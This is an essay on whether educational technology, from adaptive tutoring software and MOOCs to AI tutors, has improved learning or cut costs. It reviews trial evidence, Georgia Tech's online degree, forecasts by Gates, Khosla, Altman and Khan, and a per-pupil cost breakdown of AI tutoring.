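Here p is the previous probability that the student knows the skill, s is the chance of making a mistake despite knowing it, and g is the chance of guessing correctly without knowing it. If p is 50%, s is 10% and g is 20%, a correct step raises the estimate to 82% and a wrong one lowers it to 11%. The program then raises the estimate slightly because the student may have learned something from the attempt. It keeps setting problems that use the skill until the estimate reaches 95%. This is a more refined version of Suppes's rule about 80% and 60%, and the program applies it separately to each skill in the course.

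### What the trials found

The US Department of Education ran a $10 million trial of 15 reading and mathematics programs, most of them simpler than Cognitive Tutor. Researchers randomly assigned teachers in more than 100 schools to use the programs or not. Education Week's *Federal Study Finds No Edge for Students Using Technology-Based Reading and Math* (2007) reported no difference in achievement after the first year. THE Journal (2007) detailed the results for first-grade reading, which covered 2,619 pupils in 43 schools. The effects ranged from −0.01 to 0.06 SD, and none was statistically significant.

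The trial had many more pupils than most of the television studies, enough that it would probably have detected a large benefit. The comparison is also more useful because the programs were commercial products in ordinary classrooms. But the trial averaged good and bad products together, and many teachers were using the programs for the first time.

Adults did not do much better. SRI International, a research institute, analysed data from almost 20,000 college students who took courses with adaptive software between 2013 and 2015. In most cases the software did not raise their grades or make them more likely to pass, according to The Hechinger Report. SRI also studied programs for adults learning basic reading and mathematics. Only two of the 13 effects it estimated were statistically reliable, one positive and one negative, according to EdSurge's *Education Technology Tools for Adult Learners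 Get Mixed Results From SRI Study* (2017). Teachers in that study said they had too little time to plan how to use the programs.

Some programs did produce clear gains. In *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2014), Pane, Griffin and colleagues at RAND reported a randomised trial with about 25,000 students in 147 schools across seven states. The software had no significant benefit in the first year. In the second, high-school students who used it scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher, enough to lift a median student to the 58th percentile. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant. The delay suggests teachers needed a year to learn to use the software well. RAND put the extra cost at roughly $70 per student per year. Classes were meant to spend three days a week on ordinary lessons and two on the software, with their teacher present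 for both.

ASSISTments, a less ambitious program, lets pupils do their usual mathematics homework online, where they find out at once whether each answer is right and can ask for hints. The teacher gets a report before the next lesson and can use it to go over the problems that most of the class got wrong. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial with 2,850 seventh-graders in 43 Maine schools, in which ASSISTments raised scores by 0.18 SD. The software was free, and Maine already gave every seventh-grader a laptop, so the added cost was mainly training and support for teachers. The gain may have come as much from better-informed teachers as from the hints.

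The largest gains were in Delhi. In *Disrupting Education?* (2019), Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian studied 619 pupils who had applied to after-school centres that used a program called Mindspark. A lottery gave about half of them free places. After four and a half months, the winners were ahead by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi, even though many often missed sessions.

Mindspark was especially useful because many pupils were years behind the official curriculum. The average sixth-grader was about two and a half grades behind in mathematics, so most of the class could not follow a teacher who kept to the textbook. Mindspark tested each child and started at the child's level. Television could not have done this, and one teacher would find it very hard with a class of pupils at different levels.

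But pupils who won a place also got more teaching. Each visit lasted 90 minutes, half on the computer and half in a group of about 15 with a human assistant, while the pupils who lost the lottery got neither. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the group teaching. Mindspark was cheap for what it achieved, but its cost of about $15 per pupil per month added about two-thirds to the roughly $22 spent by the government schools that the same children attended during the day.

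### Bloom's two standard deviations

People who expect much more from computer tutors often cite Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. In *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), he reported that the average student with a personal tutor scored two SD higher than the average student in an ordinary class, which would put the tutored student at about the 98th percentile of that class. Bloom thought tutoring "too costly for most societies to bear on a large scale" and challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked as well. Sal Khan repeated the two-SD figure in 2023 when presenting Khanmigo, an AI tutor.

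The figure came from experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They taught children in grades four, five and eight about probability or map-making for three weeks, then tested them on exactly that material. Children usually gain far more on such a test than on a broad examination, because the comparison group starts with almost no knowledge of the material and the teaching covers everything on the test.

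The tutored children had other advantages. Whenever they did badly on a quiz, they received corrections and tried again, a method called mastery learning. Classes that used mastery learning without tutors gained about one SD, so tutoring itself can account for only about half of Bloom's figure. *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2011) points out that the tutors also required children to score 90% on a quiz before moving on, while the mastery classes required 80%.

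VanLehn's review put the average effect of human tutoring at 0.79 SD. Programs that followed each step of a student's working achieved 0.76 SD, while those that checked only the final answer achieved 0.31 SD. This suggested that software could nearly meet Bloom's challenge of matching a human tutor, but it also meant that tutoring was much less effective than Bloom had thought.

Even these averages depend heavily on the test. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) reviewed 50 evaluations and found an average effect of 0.73 SD on tests that researchers or teachers had written to fit the course, but only 0.13 SD on standardised tests. The RAND trial's 0.20 SD is unsurprising, because a program can teach its own material very well and still make little difference to scores on an exam covering a whole year's work.

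Human tutoring also has smaller effects in ordinary use. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) combined 265 randomised trials in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* and found an average effect of about 0.4 SD. In programmes with at least a thousand pupils, the effect was less than half as large. An AI tutor that matched the human tutors in those large programmes would be well worth having, especially if it were nearly free, but it would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to somewhere near the 57th rather than the 98th.

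### The five-percent problem

In *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt examined studies publicised by the makers of popular mathematics programs. A study of Khan Academy reported a gain of 0.26 SD for students who used it for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of students did so. Studies of other well-known programs, including DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, also reported gains for students who met the recommended level of use. Holt found that usually only a small minority of students met it.

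If 5% of pupils gain 0.26 SD and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.013 SD. At that rate of use, a licence that costs $10 per pupil costs $200 for each pupil who uses it as directed. A district that looks only at the 0.26 SD gain and the $10 fee will overestimate the value it gets for its money.

Even the gain among the 5% may not be due to the program, since pupils who do their half-hour every week are likely to be more diligent or to have better-organised teachers. In the federal trial, fourth-graders who spent longer on the reading software also scored higher, but the study's director, Mark Dynarski, told Education Week (2007) that this did not prove that more time on the software would help. The RAND and Delhi trials avoided this problem by counting every pupil with access to the program, however little they used it.

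Low take-up doesn't mean that the programs are bad, because some of the missing 95% might have learned a lot if a teacher had set aside time and insisted that they use them. Holt suspects that the programs suit confident and motivated pupils best, so the pupils who most need help get least from them. If so, a school needs adults to get pupils started and keep them working, and their time will usually cost much more than the licence.

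### Did any of these programs replace teachers?

None of the successful trials raised the number of students per teacher, which Jamison and colleagues had called the main way to substitute capital for labour in schools. Cognitive Tutor and ASSISTments supplemented the usual teacher, and Mindspark ran after school with its own assistants.

The price of computers was no longer the obstacle. A $300 laptop that lasts four years costs about 42 cents an hour if a pupil uses it for an hour each school day. That is about five cents in 1966 prices, a fifth of the original target, which covered all costs. Yet the number of pupils per teacher in American schools kept falling.

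Some colleges did use computers to cut teaching costs. In 1997 Virginia Tech opened its Math Emporium, a former department store with hundreds of computers, where students worked through courses and assistants walked around to help. Twigg (2003), in *Improving Learning and Lowering Costs*, reports that the change reduced the cost of teaching linear algebra from $91 to $21 per student. Twigg ran the programme that promoted such changes, and the comparison was not randomised. Still, software did replace paid teaching time here, in a subject with clear right answers and for students admitted to a selective university.

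Weaker students did worse under a similar model, which public colleges in Tennessee adopted for remedial mathematics. Lecturers acted as tutors while students worked at their own pace on computers. Researchers compared colleges that switched at different times and found that community-college students assigned to the new courses were less likely to pass their first college-level mathematics course and less likely to earn an associate degree within six years. A college might have saved money on each remedial course and still spent more per graduate.

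The clearest attempt to replace teaching time with computers in ordinary schools was at Rocketship, a network of charter schools that began in California. Its pupils spent about a quarter of the day in a computer lab with hourly-paid staff, so each school needed fewer qualified teachers. The network estimated that this saved about $500,000 per school per year. It spent the money on higher pay for the remaining teachers, extra help for pupils, and training, so its total spending did not fall.

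## What became of the forecast that online courses would replace universities?

While schools were adding software to ordinary classes, some people expected online courses to replace most universities. In 2011 two computer scientists, Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig, put their Stanford course on artificial intelligence online for free, and more people enrolled than Stanford had students. Thrun later co-founded Udacity, one of three large American providers of massive open online courses (MOOCs). The others were Coursera, also a company, and edX, which Harvard and MIT founded in 2012.

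### The forecasts and their deadlines

Thrun made the most extreme forecast. In the Wired article *The Stanford Education Experiment Could Change Higher Learning Forever*, Leckart (2012) reported Thrun's prediction that in 10 years job applicants would boast of their Udacity degrees, and that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education. Udacity had "a shot at being one of them", according to the passage as quoted in Hack Education's *Minding the Future* (2013).

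Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, set a nearer deadline in *The Innovative University* (2011). He predicted that as many as half of America's private non-profit colleges would close within 10 to 15 years, according to a news report quoted by Econlib. In 2013, Christensen and Michael Horn made a milder forecast that the bottom 25% of every tier would disappear or merge in 10 to 15 years. *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?* (Horn, 2018) repeats that forecast.

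*Why Online Education Works*, a November 2012 essay by the economist Alex Tabarrok, explained why this might happen. It began with a 15-minute talk that had drawn nearly 700,000 views online. That came to 175,000 student-hours of teaching, compared with about 54,000 in ten years of classroom work. Tabarrok compared a classroom lecture to a play and an online lecture to a film, whose larger audience lets the producer hire the best performers. He thought online teaching could break the cost disease, which he later wrote about with Helland, but gave no date and no figure for the savings.

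In a follow-up two years later, *The Industrial Organization of Online Education*, Cowen and Tabarrok added that producers with a larger audience have more reason to spend on quality, so the fixed cost rises too. The cost of developing a leading video game, for example, had risen roughly a hundredfold in twenty years. If a course gets ten times the students and its makers spend ten times as much on it, the students get a better course at the same fixed cost per student.

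Critics had heard similar forecasts before. In 1997 James Koch, the president of Old Dominion University in Virginia, predicted that universities would barely exist in twenty years because of interactive television, which let distant classes see and question a lecturer. According to Minding the Campus' *Higher Ed's Non-Revolution of the 90s*, the University of Virginia's engineering school used the technology well, but it was not cheap because it needed special classrooms, camera operators and satellite time. Old Dominion later added a football team and a fitness centre to attract students to its campus. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Tabarrok's, argued in Bet On It's *Higher Education* that if recorded lectures could close colleges, videotape would already have done it.

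Alan Ryan, who had given some of the Open University's first radio talks, replied to Tabarrok that he welcomed free courses because thousands of people would learn something cheaply, even if most dropped out. But he feared a system in which well-off students got personal attention and everyone else got a mass-produced course. Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar, compared MOOCs to "fancy textbooks" and complained that promoters counted everyone who signed up, including those who later left.

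### Who took the courses, and who finished

Most people who registered for MOOCs did not finish them. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) analysed all 261 MOOCs that Harvard and MIT had run on edX up to May 2018, which had drawn 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people. In an average course, 52% of those who registered never opened the material. The completion rates below exclude them.

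| Year | Participants who completed the course | New learners who registered again the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | – | 38% |
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 27% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 23% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 12% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 10% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | – |

The article's main text gives the last return rate as 7%, but its counts of learners support 10%, and the decline is steep with either figure.

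A low completion rate is weaker evidence of failure for a free course than for a degree, because many people only want to look around or learn one thing. Between 12% and 18% of those who told a survey that they meant to finish did so, compared with about half of those who paid for a certificate. Paying may have kept some people going, but the most determined students were probably also the most willing to pay.

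Researchers tried to raise these rates with short exercises at the start of a course, such as questionnaires. Small early studies looked promising, but a much larger study found no simple exercise that worked across courses. Justin Reich, who worked on the larger study, called the experience "depressing, frustrating and deflating" in EdSurge's *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result* (2020).

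The courses also attracted fewer people from poor countries than their founders had hoped. In 2017–18, learners in the countries that the United Nations ranks highest for human development made 56% of registrations and earned 69% of certificates. Learners in the lowest-ranked group of countries made 3% of registrations and earned 298 certificates.

Udacity's Sebastian Thrun said in a talk that 470,000 Californians were on waiting lists for community colleges (Corcoran, 2013, *Udacity's Sebastian Thrun On the Future of Education*). In January 2013, Udacity and San Jose State University began offering three online mathematics and statistics courses for college credit. MIT Technology Review's *Sebastian Thrun on the Future of Learning* (2013) gives the fee for credit as $150. Students passed much less often than those taking the same subjects on campus, and the university suspended the trial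 that July. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the online group included people who had already failed remedial mathematics and some who were still in high school. Pass rates rose sharply in a summer session, but many of the summer students already had degrees.

### What the companies sold instead

The providers had planned to give courses away and charge for certificates. That required learners to keep coming back, but Reich told EdSurge in *Article in Journal Science Argues MOOC Participation Is Declining As Providers Pivot* (2019) that people have "natural moments to stop taking courses". The companies turned to customers with more money. By 2015 Udacity was selling a six-to-nine-month "nanodegree" in Android programming for $200 a month, according to MIT Technology Review's *Uber for Education* (2015). By the end of 2018 all three providers had put some of their free material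 behind paywalls and were helping universities sell online master's degrees.

This put them in competition with companies such as 2U, which had long run online degrees for universities in return for a share of the tuition. 2U bought edX for $800 million in 2021 and went through bankruptcy in 2024. Accenture, a consulting firm, bought Udacity, also in 2024. Coursera went public in 2021 and agreed in December 2025 to merge with Udemy, which sells short courses by independent teachers. Coursera still sells degrees, including a Master of Science in Computer Science from Clemson University that costs $20,280 plus a fee each semester.

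Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente expected degrees of this kind to cost half or a quarter as much as typical American online degrees for professionals. Most of the saving would come from larger classes, automatic marking and less contact with teachers. One university had already tested this substitution claim on a large scale.

### Georgia Tech's $7,000 degree

In January 2014 the Georgia Institute of Technology began teaching its master's degree in computer science online, using Udacity's platform and about $4 million from AT&T. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2019) puts the price at about $7,000, compared with $45,000 for out-of-state students on campus. The online degree has the same name and grading standards as the campus degree.

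Each course initially cost about $300,000 to produce. Professors received $20,000 for creating one and $10,000 each time they taught it. If 500 students take a course each time it runs, and it runs ten times before it needs replacing, production costs $60 per student and the professor's teaching fee $20, out of roughly $700 in tuition. With only 50 students each time, these costs would total $800 per student and the course would lose money.

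The cost of teaching assistants rises with enrollment, because each one marks work and answers questions for only about 50 students. One professor, Ashok Goel, built a program named Jill to answer questions in an online forum, and revealed only late in the semester that Jill was not a person. The degree was making money by 2015, and by autumn 2016 it had repaid the department's investment.

The online students seem to have learned as much as those on campus. Markers who didn't know which group had written each final exam gave the online students slightly higher grades, although those students may have known more at the start. Of those who began in 2014, 62% were still enrolled two years later. That is far higher than usual for a MOOC, but these students were graduates who had applied, been accepted and paid.

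Goodman and colleagues examined whether the degree took students from other universities. Applicants to the online version were 34 on average and typically Americans with jobs, while applicants to the campus version were 24 on average and usually from India or China. Fewer than 0.2% of nearly 18,000 applicants applied to both versions. In a survey, 69% of online applicants said that not having to commute or move was extremely important, and 53% said the same about cost.

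An accident of the first admissions round provided a stronger test. To keep the first class small, the admissions officer read applications in order of undergraduate grades and stopped after finding about 500 people to admit immediately. The cut-off fell at a grade average of 3.26, which no applicant could have known in advance. People just above and just below it were therefore very similar, but those above were about 20 percentage points more likely to get in. (Some of those below received offers later.)

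Applicants just above the cut-off were about 20 percentage points more likely to enrol in the online degree, and no less likely to enrol in a different one. If Georgia Tech had been taking students from other universities, applicants above the cut-off should have been less likely to enrol elsewhere. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that up to about a third of the extra students would otherwise have done so. But fewer than 20% of applicants just below the cut-off enrolled anywhere else, so nearly all the extra students would probably not have taken a degree otherwise.

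Like Mexico's television schools, the programme therefore provided cheap places for people who would otherwise have had none. It was enrolling about 1,660 new students a year, and most of their tuition was new spending on education. Goodman and colleagues estimated that it would raise the number of Americans earning master's degrees in computer science each year by about 7%.

The programme kept growing. Georgia Tech's *Surveyed Alumni Nearly Unanimous in Saying OMSCS Program Worth the Investment* reports that enrolment had risen by nearly 3,000% from the original 380 students, which implies more than 11,000. The price has also stayed low. Georgia Tech's *Online Master of Science in Computer Science (OMSCS) Tuition and Fees* lists $225 per credit hour and $129 per semester for autumn 2025. At those rates a typical student pays about $7,600 for the degree, up from about $6,500 at summer 2025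 rates. That is still about a fifth less than in 2014 after adjusting for inflation.

### Did other online degrees become cheap?

Few universities have matched Georgia Tech's price. UT Austin's *Master's in Artificial Intelligence* comes fairly close, at $10,000 plus fees. Clemson charges twice as much, and 30 credits at the University of Maryland would cost about $25,500 at the rate in its *Summer 2026 Tuition Online MS*. All these universities can record and reuse lectures, so the technology alone doesn't explain the differences. Some teach smaller classes, and a university with a good reputation may charge what students or their employers will pay.

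Online bachelor's degrees spread quickly even before MOOCs. They grew from 4,000 in 2002 to 75,000 in 2012, or 5% of the American total, according to Deming and colleagues (2015), cited by Goodman and colleagues. The 2015 paper, *Can Online Learning Bend the Higher Education Cost Curve?*, also found that colleges with more online students charged lower tuition, and that online prices fell between 2006 and 2013, after inflation and relative to other colleges.

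This is the best broad evidence that online teaching made degrees cheaper, but colleges that teach mostly online differ from others in many ways. Employers also seem to have valued some of the degrees less. In a 2016 experiment, Deming and colleagues sent fictitious job applications to employers. Applicants with business degrees from online for-profit colleges were 22% less likely to hear back than those with business degrees from unselective public colleges.

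In a 2012 randomised trial by Bowen and colleagues, students took introductory statistics either in a traditional class or in a hybrid course that combined software with a weekly meeting. Cowen and Tabarrok report that the hybrid students learned as much in 25% less time, and that the course cost 36% to 57% less to run. However, the cost savings came from a simulation of staffing, and no college's budget had fallen by that much.

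According to the studies that Goodman and colleagues reviewed, students generally learn less in purely online courses than in person, and those who were already struggling lose the most. Advisers and tutors can help these students, but their salaries use up part of what online teaching saves. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente suspected that highly effective online teaching for a wide range of students might cost about as much as teaching them on campus.

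### How the forecasts turned out

When Thrun's ten years ended in 2022, Udacity was known for short courses in technical skills. The most successful degree it had helped to create was offered under Georgia Tech's name. The forecast about ten institutions runs until 2062, but there is little sign of it coming true. Armesto (2026) reported record enrolment in Georgia's public universities, which include Georgia Tech. Established universities took up online teaching and sold it under their own names. Georgia Tech, for example, is planning an online master's in artificial intelligence for 2027 (Georgia Tech, 2026).

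Christensen's 15-year forecast period ended in 2026 with most private non-profit colleges still open, although closures had increased. Between 2004 and 2014, an average of five four-year public and non-profit colleges closed each year, out of about 2,300. The credit-rating agency Moody's expected closures to triple and mergers to double by 2017. Horn calculated that 15 years at those rates would remove about 13% of these colleges, roughly half the share predicted in the milder 2013 forecast, which runs until 2028.

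A wave of closures would not prove that online courses caused it. Horn also blames falling numbers of 18-year-olds and heavy discounting, which left new students paying about half the advertised tuition. For-profit colleges, several of which were early to teach online, closed fastest. ListEdTech counted 364 closures of four-year institutions of all kinds from 2013 to 2016, 239 of them in the final year.

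Tabarrok was right about unit cost, and Georgia Tech's online degree shows that the learning claim can hold for well-prepared adults. The degree also supports the substitution claim in a limited sense, because it takes far less of a professor's time per student than a campus course does. But it mostly taught students who would not have attended a campus, so it gave universities little reason to cut campus staff. None of this evidence shows total spending per student falling across a university or the country.

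The MOOCs did rather well if judged as free education rather than as a replacement for universities. In the five years from 2013 to 2018, people completed Harvard and MIT courses about 293,000 times. If each of the 261 courses cost $200,000 to $300,000 to make, as Georgia Tech's did, production cost about $180 to $270 per completion, much less than an American university usually charges for a course. About 79,000 of the certificates that the two universities awarded between 2012 and 2018 went to people outside the most developed countries. Learners, including those who never finished, spent more than 48 million hours on the courses. By Tabarrok's count of how much one lecturer teaches in a decade, that equals ten years of teaching by nearly 900 lecturers.

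## What is forecast for AI, and what would have to happen for prices to fall?

The forecasts about online courses mostly concerned universities. Forecasts about AI also cover schools and medicine, and some put the price close to zero.

In February 2025, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said on a television talk show that great doctors and great teachers were still rare. He expected AI to make great medical advice and great tutoring "free, commonplace" within a decade, according to NBC DFW. In the longer transcript in Grabien's *Bill Gates*, he reasoned that computing was once expensive and "basically became free". He thought intelligence would follow, which would solve the shortage of doctors. His argument resembles the one made for television in the 1950s, and he promised more of a scarce service without promising that anyone's budget would fall.

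Computing is a poor precedent for lower spending, because the world spends far more on it now than in 1965. The cost of a transistor has fallen since then from about $1 to a fraction of a millionth of a cent, but Danco points out that people found so many new uses for computers that they consume trillions of times more computing.

Gates's forecast is already partly true as a claim about unit cost, because free chatbots will explain algebra or answer a medical question at any hour. Business Today's *Optimism with caveats* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Gates was still optimistic that AI would widen access to health care and education, although he wrote that there were "footnotes to my optimism" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

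### Forecasts with dates and prices

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, has made the most specific forecasts. *Plausible tomorrows* (Khosla, 2024), a set of slides about the years 2035 to 2049, predicts nearly free AI doctors for everyone and AI tutors for every child. At a New York conference, Khosla predicted nearly free doctors in 10 to 15 years and said full adoption of free expertise could take 20 to 25, according to Quartz. He has also called AI tutors "far superior to human tutors", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Vinod Khosla*.

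In March 2026 Khosla went further and predicted that from about 2030 AI would be able to do 80% of all jobs. He suspected that by 2040 $30,000, or perhaps even $10,000, would buy much more than a $100,000 income buys now (Fortune, 2026), including education, health care, housing and food (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*). Four months later, he responded to Elon Musk's claim that money would not matter by 2036 by saying this would be true "only if the politics permits" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

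Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked more about the price of AI than the price of schools or hospitals. In March 2026 he said his goal was AI "too cheap to meter" (Fortune, 2026), a phrase that Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used about electricity in 1954. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman expected profit margins to fall dramatically on most goods and services. He has also made the argument about access that suited Telesecundaria so well. In July 2025 he said that in much of the developing world, the alternative to a ChatGPT doctor is "nothing at all" (Fortune, 2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, but that forecast concerns cures rather than prices.

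Sal Khan is the only one of these forecasters who runs a large teaching organisation, and he has revised his forecast the most. In 2023 he promised every student on the planet "an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor". Three years later he said that his AI tutor, Khanmigo, had been "a non-event" for many students because they hardly used it, according to the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He now thinks "our biggest lever is really investing in the human systems", which would cost money. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan denies that AI tutoring has failed. The redesigned version he describes is a supplement to teachers. It is built into the practice problems and, he says, frees teachers to motivate pupils and work with small groups.

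| Who | Forecast | Deadline | Claims involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, 2023 | A personal AI tutor for every student | None | Learning |
| Khosla, 2024 | Nearly free AI doctors and tutors | 2035–2049 | Learning, unit cost |
| Gates, 2025 | Free tutoring and medical advice | About 2035 | Learning, unit cost |
| Altman, 2025–26 | AI too cheap to meter; lower margins on most things | None | Unit cost |
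| Khosla, 2026 | $10,000 to $30,000 buys more than $100,000 does now | 2040 | Unit cost, substitution, spending |

Khosla and Altman stand to profit if people believe them, as Edison did when he predicted that films would replace textbooks. That is a reason for caution, though it doesn't make them wrong. The 2026 forecast has the merit of being easy to test. For $10,000 to buy what $100,000 buys now, prices would have to fall by 90% in 14 years, or about 15% a year, but American school spending per pupil rose by 6.6% in the latest year on record.

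### How much of a school's budget could AI save?

Suppose AI takes over a share s of the paid work in a service, at negligible cost, and nothing else changes. If labour accounts for a share L of the total cost, then:

largest possible saving = s × L

The National Center for Education Statistics breaks American school spending down by purpose. Applying the rough proportions of recent years to the $17,619 per pupil of fiscal 2024 gives this budget:

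| Purpose | Share of spending | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, mostly teachers and classroom aides | 60% | $10,570 |
| Counsellors, librarians, principals, administration | 23% | $4,050 |
| Running and maintaining buildings | 9% | $1,590 |
| Transport | 4% | $700 |
| Food and other services | 4% | $700 |

Pay and benefits for all staff, including bus drivers and cooks, come to about 80% of the total. Instructional staff alone account for about 53%, if the long-run average that Helland and Tabarrok calculated still holds. The formula then gives the most that a school could save per pupil:

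| Share of the work AI does for nothing | Instructional staff only | All staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $930 | $1,410 |
| 25% | $2,330 | $3,520 |
| 50% | $4,670 | $7,050 |
| 100% | $9,340 | $14,100 |

Even if AI did all the teaching for free, and no adult had to watch the children, a school would still cost about $8,300 per pupil. Free AI tutors alone therefore could not cut the price of schooling by 60%. Khosla's forecast of a 90% fall would require schools to spend less than $1,770 per pupil in today's money. Costs other than pay come to about $3,500, so buildings, buses and food would have to become much cheaper too. Khosla does expect robots to make most goods cheap, so the forecast is consistent, but it depends on those robots as well as on AI tutors.

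These are upper limits, and a school can easily save nothing. If AI saves each of a school's 20 teachers 15% of their working time by marking homework and drafting lesson plans, the total equals the time of three full-time teachers. But the teachers save that time in small amounts in the evenings, and during the day the school still has 20 classes running at once that each need an adult. Unless it merges classes or changes the timetable, it will go on paying 20 salaries and will pay for the software as well. There may still be other benefits, such as better lessons and more sleep for teachers.

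The saving also disappears if cheaper teaching leads people to want more of it. If AI does a quarter of the instructional work, each teacher can provide a third more teaching. A school can then employ a quarter fewer teachers, or keep them all and offer smaller groups, more subjects and more help for pupils who are behind. American schools have increased the number of teachers per pupil by about three-quarters since 1955, so they could plausibly choose the extra teaching.

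### What an AI tutor costs

The AI itself is cheap. AI companies charge software developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. When Anthropic released the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it charged $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million tokens of output.

Suppose a pupil and the model each send 40 messages in an hour. The pupil's messages average 50 tokens and the replies 200, and the model also needs 2,000 tokens of instructions. Because the model rereads the whole conversation before every reply, it reads about 277,000 tokens in the hour but writes only 8,000. The hour costs about 32 cents, so an hour on each of 180 school days costs about $57 a year. Developers can reduce this cost by storing text the model has already processed. At retail, Khan Academy charged families $44 a year for Khanmigo in 2024, while a chatbot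 subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, says that AI tutors could provide some of the benefits of personal teaching at much lower cost, but that they will also need devices, reliable broadband and trained teachers. The table below gives the main extra costs for an hour of AI tutoring a day. It assumes a class of 25, a six-hour teaching day, and annual costs to the school of $100,000 for a teacher and $40,000 for an aide.

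| Yearly cost per pupil | Teacher supervises | Aide supervises |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | $57 | $57 |
| $300 laptop, used for four years | $75 | $75 |
| Teacher spends an hour a week reading pupils' results | $96 | $96 |
| Adult in the room | $667 | $267 |
| Total | $895 | $495 |

Ordinary lessons with the same teacher cost $667 per pupil for the same hours. If the teacher stays in the room, the AI tutor adds $228. If an aide takes over, the school saves $172 per pupil, about 1% of its budget, but only if it employs fewer teachers as a result. Many schools already own the laptops, so their saving would be closer to $250. Making the AI free would add $57 to the saving. Equipment was also the smaller part of the cost in the computer rooms that Levin and Woo studied in Los Angeles.

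Spending on AI may not stay this low either, because people tend to use more AI as it improves. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a February 2025 passage in which Altman estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and added that "lower prices lead to much more use". If the price per token falls by 90% while use rises tenfold, the bill stays the same. If our tutor wrote ten times as much text, most of it private working before each reply, and the school chose a better model at five times the price per token, the cost would rise from $57 to about $610 a year.

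e-Literate's *Today’s AI is Economically Unsustainable for Education* (2026) reports that this has already happened to businesses. Uber, for example, spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding by April. The essay argues that charging by use doesn't suit schools, which have fixed annual budgets, and that investors are subsidising the flat-rate subscriptions people buy now. It expects educational software to ration AI, perhaps by replacing the open text box with buttons for set tasks. The warning is reasonable, but coding agents can run all night without anyone watching, whereas a child can only hold so much conversation in an hour. The cost of tutoring should therefore be easier to control.

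### Schools that say AI has cut teaching time

Alpha School, a chain of private schools that began in Texas, claims that its pupils finish their academic work in about two hours a day. They use software, mostly adaptive exercises rather than chatbots, and spend the rest of the day on projects and practical skills. Adults called "guides" motivate them instead of giving ordinary lessons. Despite the reduced teaching, in 2025 the school charged about $40,000 a year in Austin and $75,000 in San Francisco, two to four times what public schools spend per pupil. A private school's fees reflect what parents will pay as well as what the school spends, so they don't prove that the method is expensive. But even with the software, the school has to employ adults and provide a building for the whole day.

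Khan is also involved in a more direct attempt to make education cheap. In April 2026 Khan Academy, the TED conference and the testing organisation ETS announced an online institute that will first offer a bachelor's degree in applied AI. Axios' *A $10K college built from scratch for the AI era* (2026) puts the planned total cost at around $10,000, and the founders' announcement, AAP's *ETS, Khan Academy and TED Announce New Institute to Reimagine Higher Education*, promises a total below $10,000. Applications should open between April and October 2027.

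An American bachelor's degree usually takes 120 credits, so $10,000 would be about $83 per credit, compared with $225 for Georgia Tech's online master's. The institute may not count credits, because it intends to award degrees for competence rather than time spent. If it charges this price without large donations, that will be good evidence for the unit-cost claim, but it won't show how the institute affects other colleges. Amit Sevak of ETS called it an addition to higher education, "not a replacement", according to The PIE News.

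### Are wages the reason these services are expensive?

The formula assumes that a service gets cheaper when it needs less labour. That is most plausible if labour made the service expensive, as Helland and Tabarrok argue. They conclude that education and health care cost more mainly because teachers, doctors and nurses cost more, and to a lesser extent because people have bought more of their time.

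Slate Star Codex sets out their evidence. Costs have risen steadily across many service industries, which suggests a common cause. They rose fastest in the 1960s and 1970s, when productivity elsewhere in the economy was growing fastest. Between 1950 and 2010, manufacturing productivity rose sixfold relative to services, and relative prices changed by a similar amount. Other explanations fit less well. Administration's share of college costs has stayed at about 16% since 1980, so it can't explain why the total rose. The industries that gained the most regulations were not generally the ones whose prices rose most.

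Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, accepts these facts but doubts that the cost disease explains even half of the increase in education and health care prices. One of his objections is that governments pay for so much of both, and he thinks prices could easily fall by 50% or more if customers paid the whole bill themselves. Tabarrok answered that health prices did not rise faster after the government introduced Medicare, its insurance for older people. Caplan replied that their growth would have slowed without Medicare. Neither can observe what would have happened without it, and Caplan offers no calculation for the 50%.

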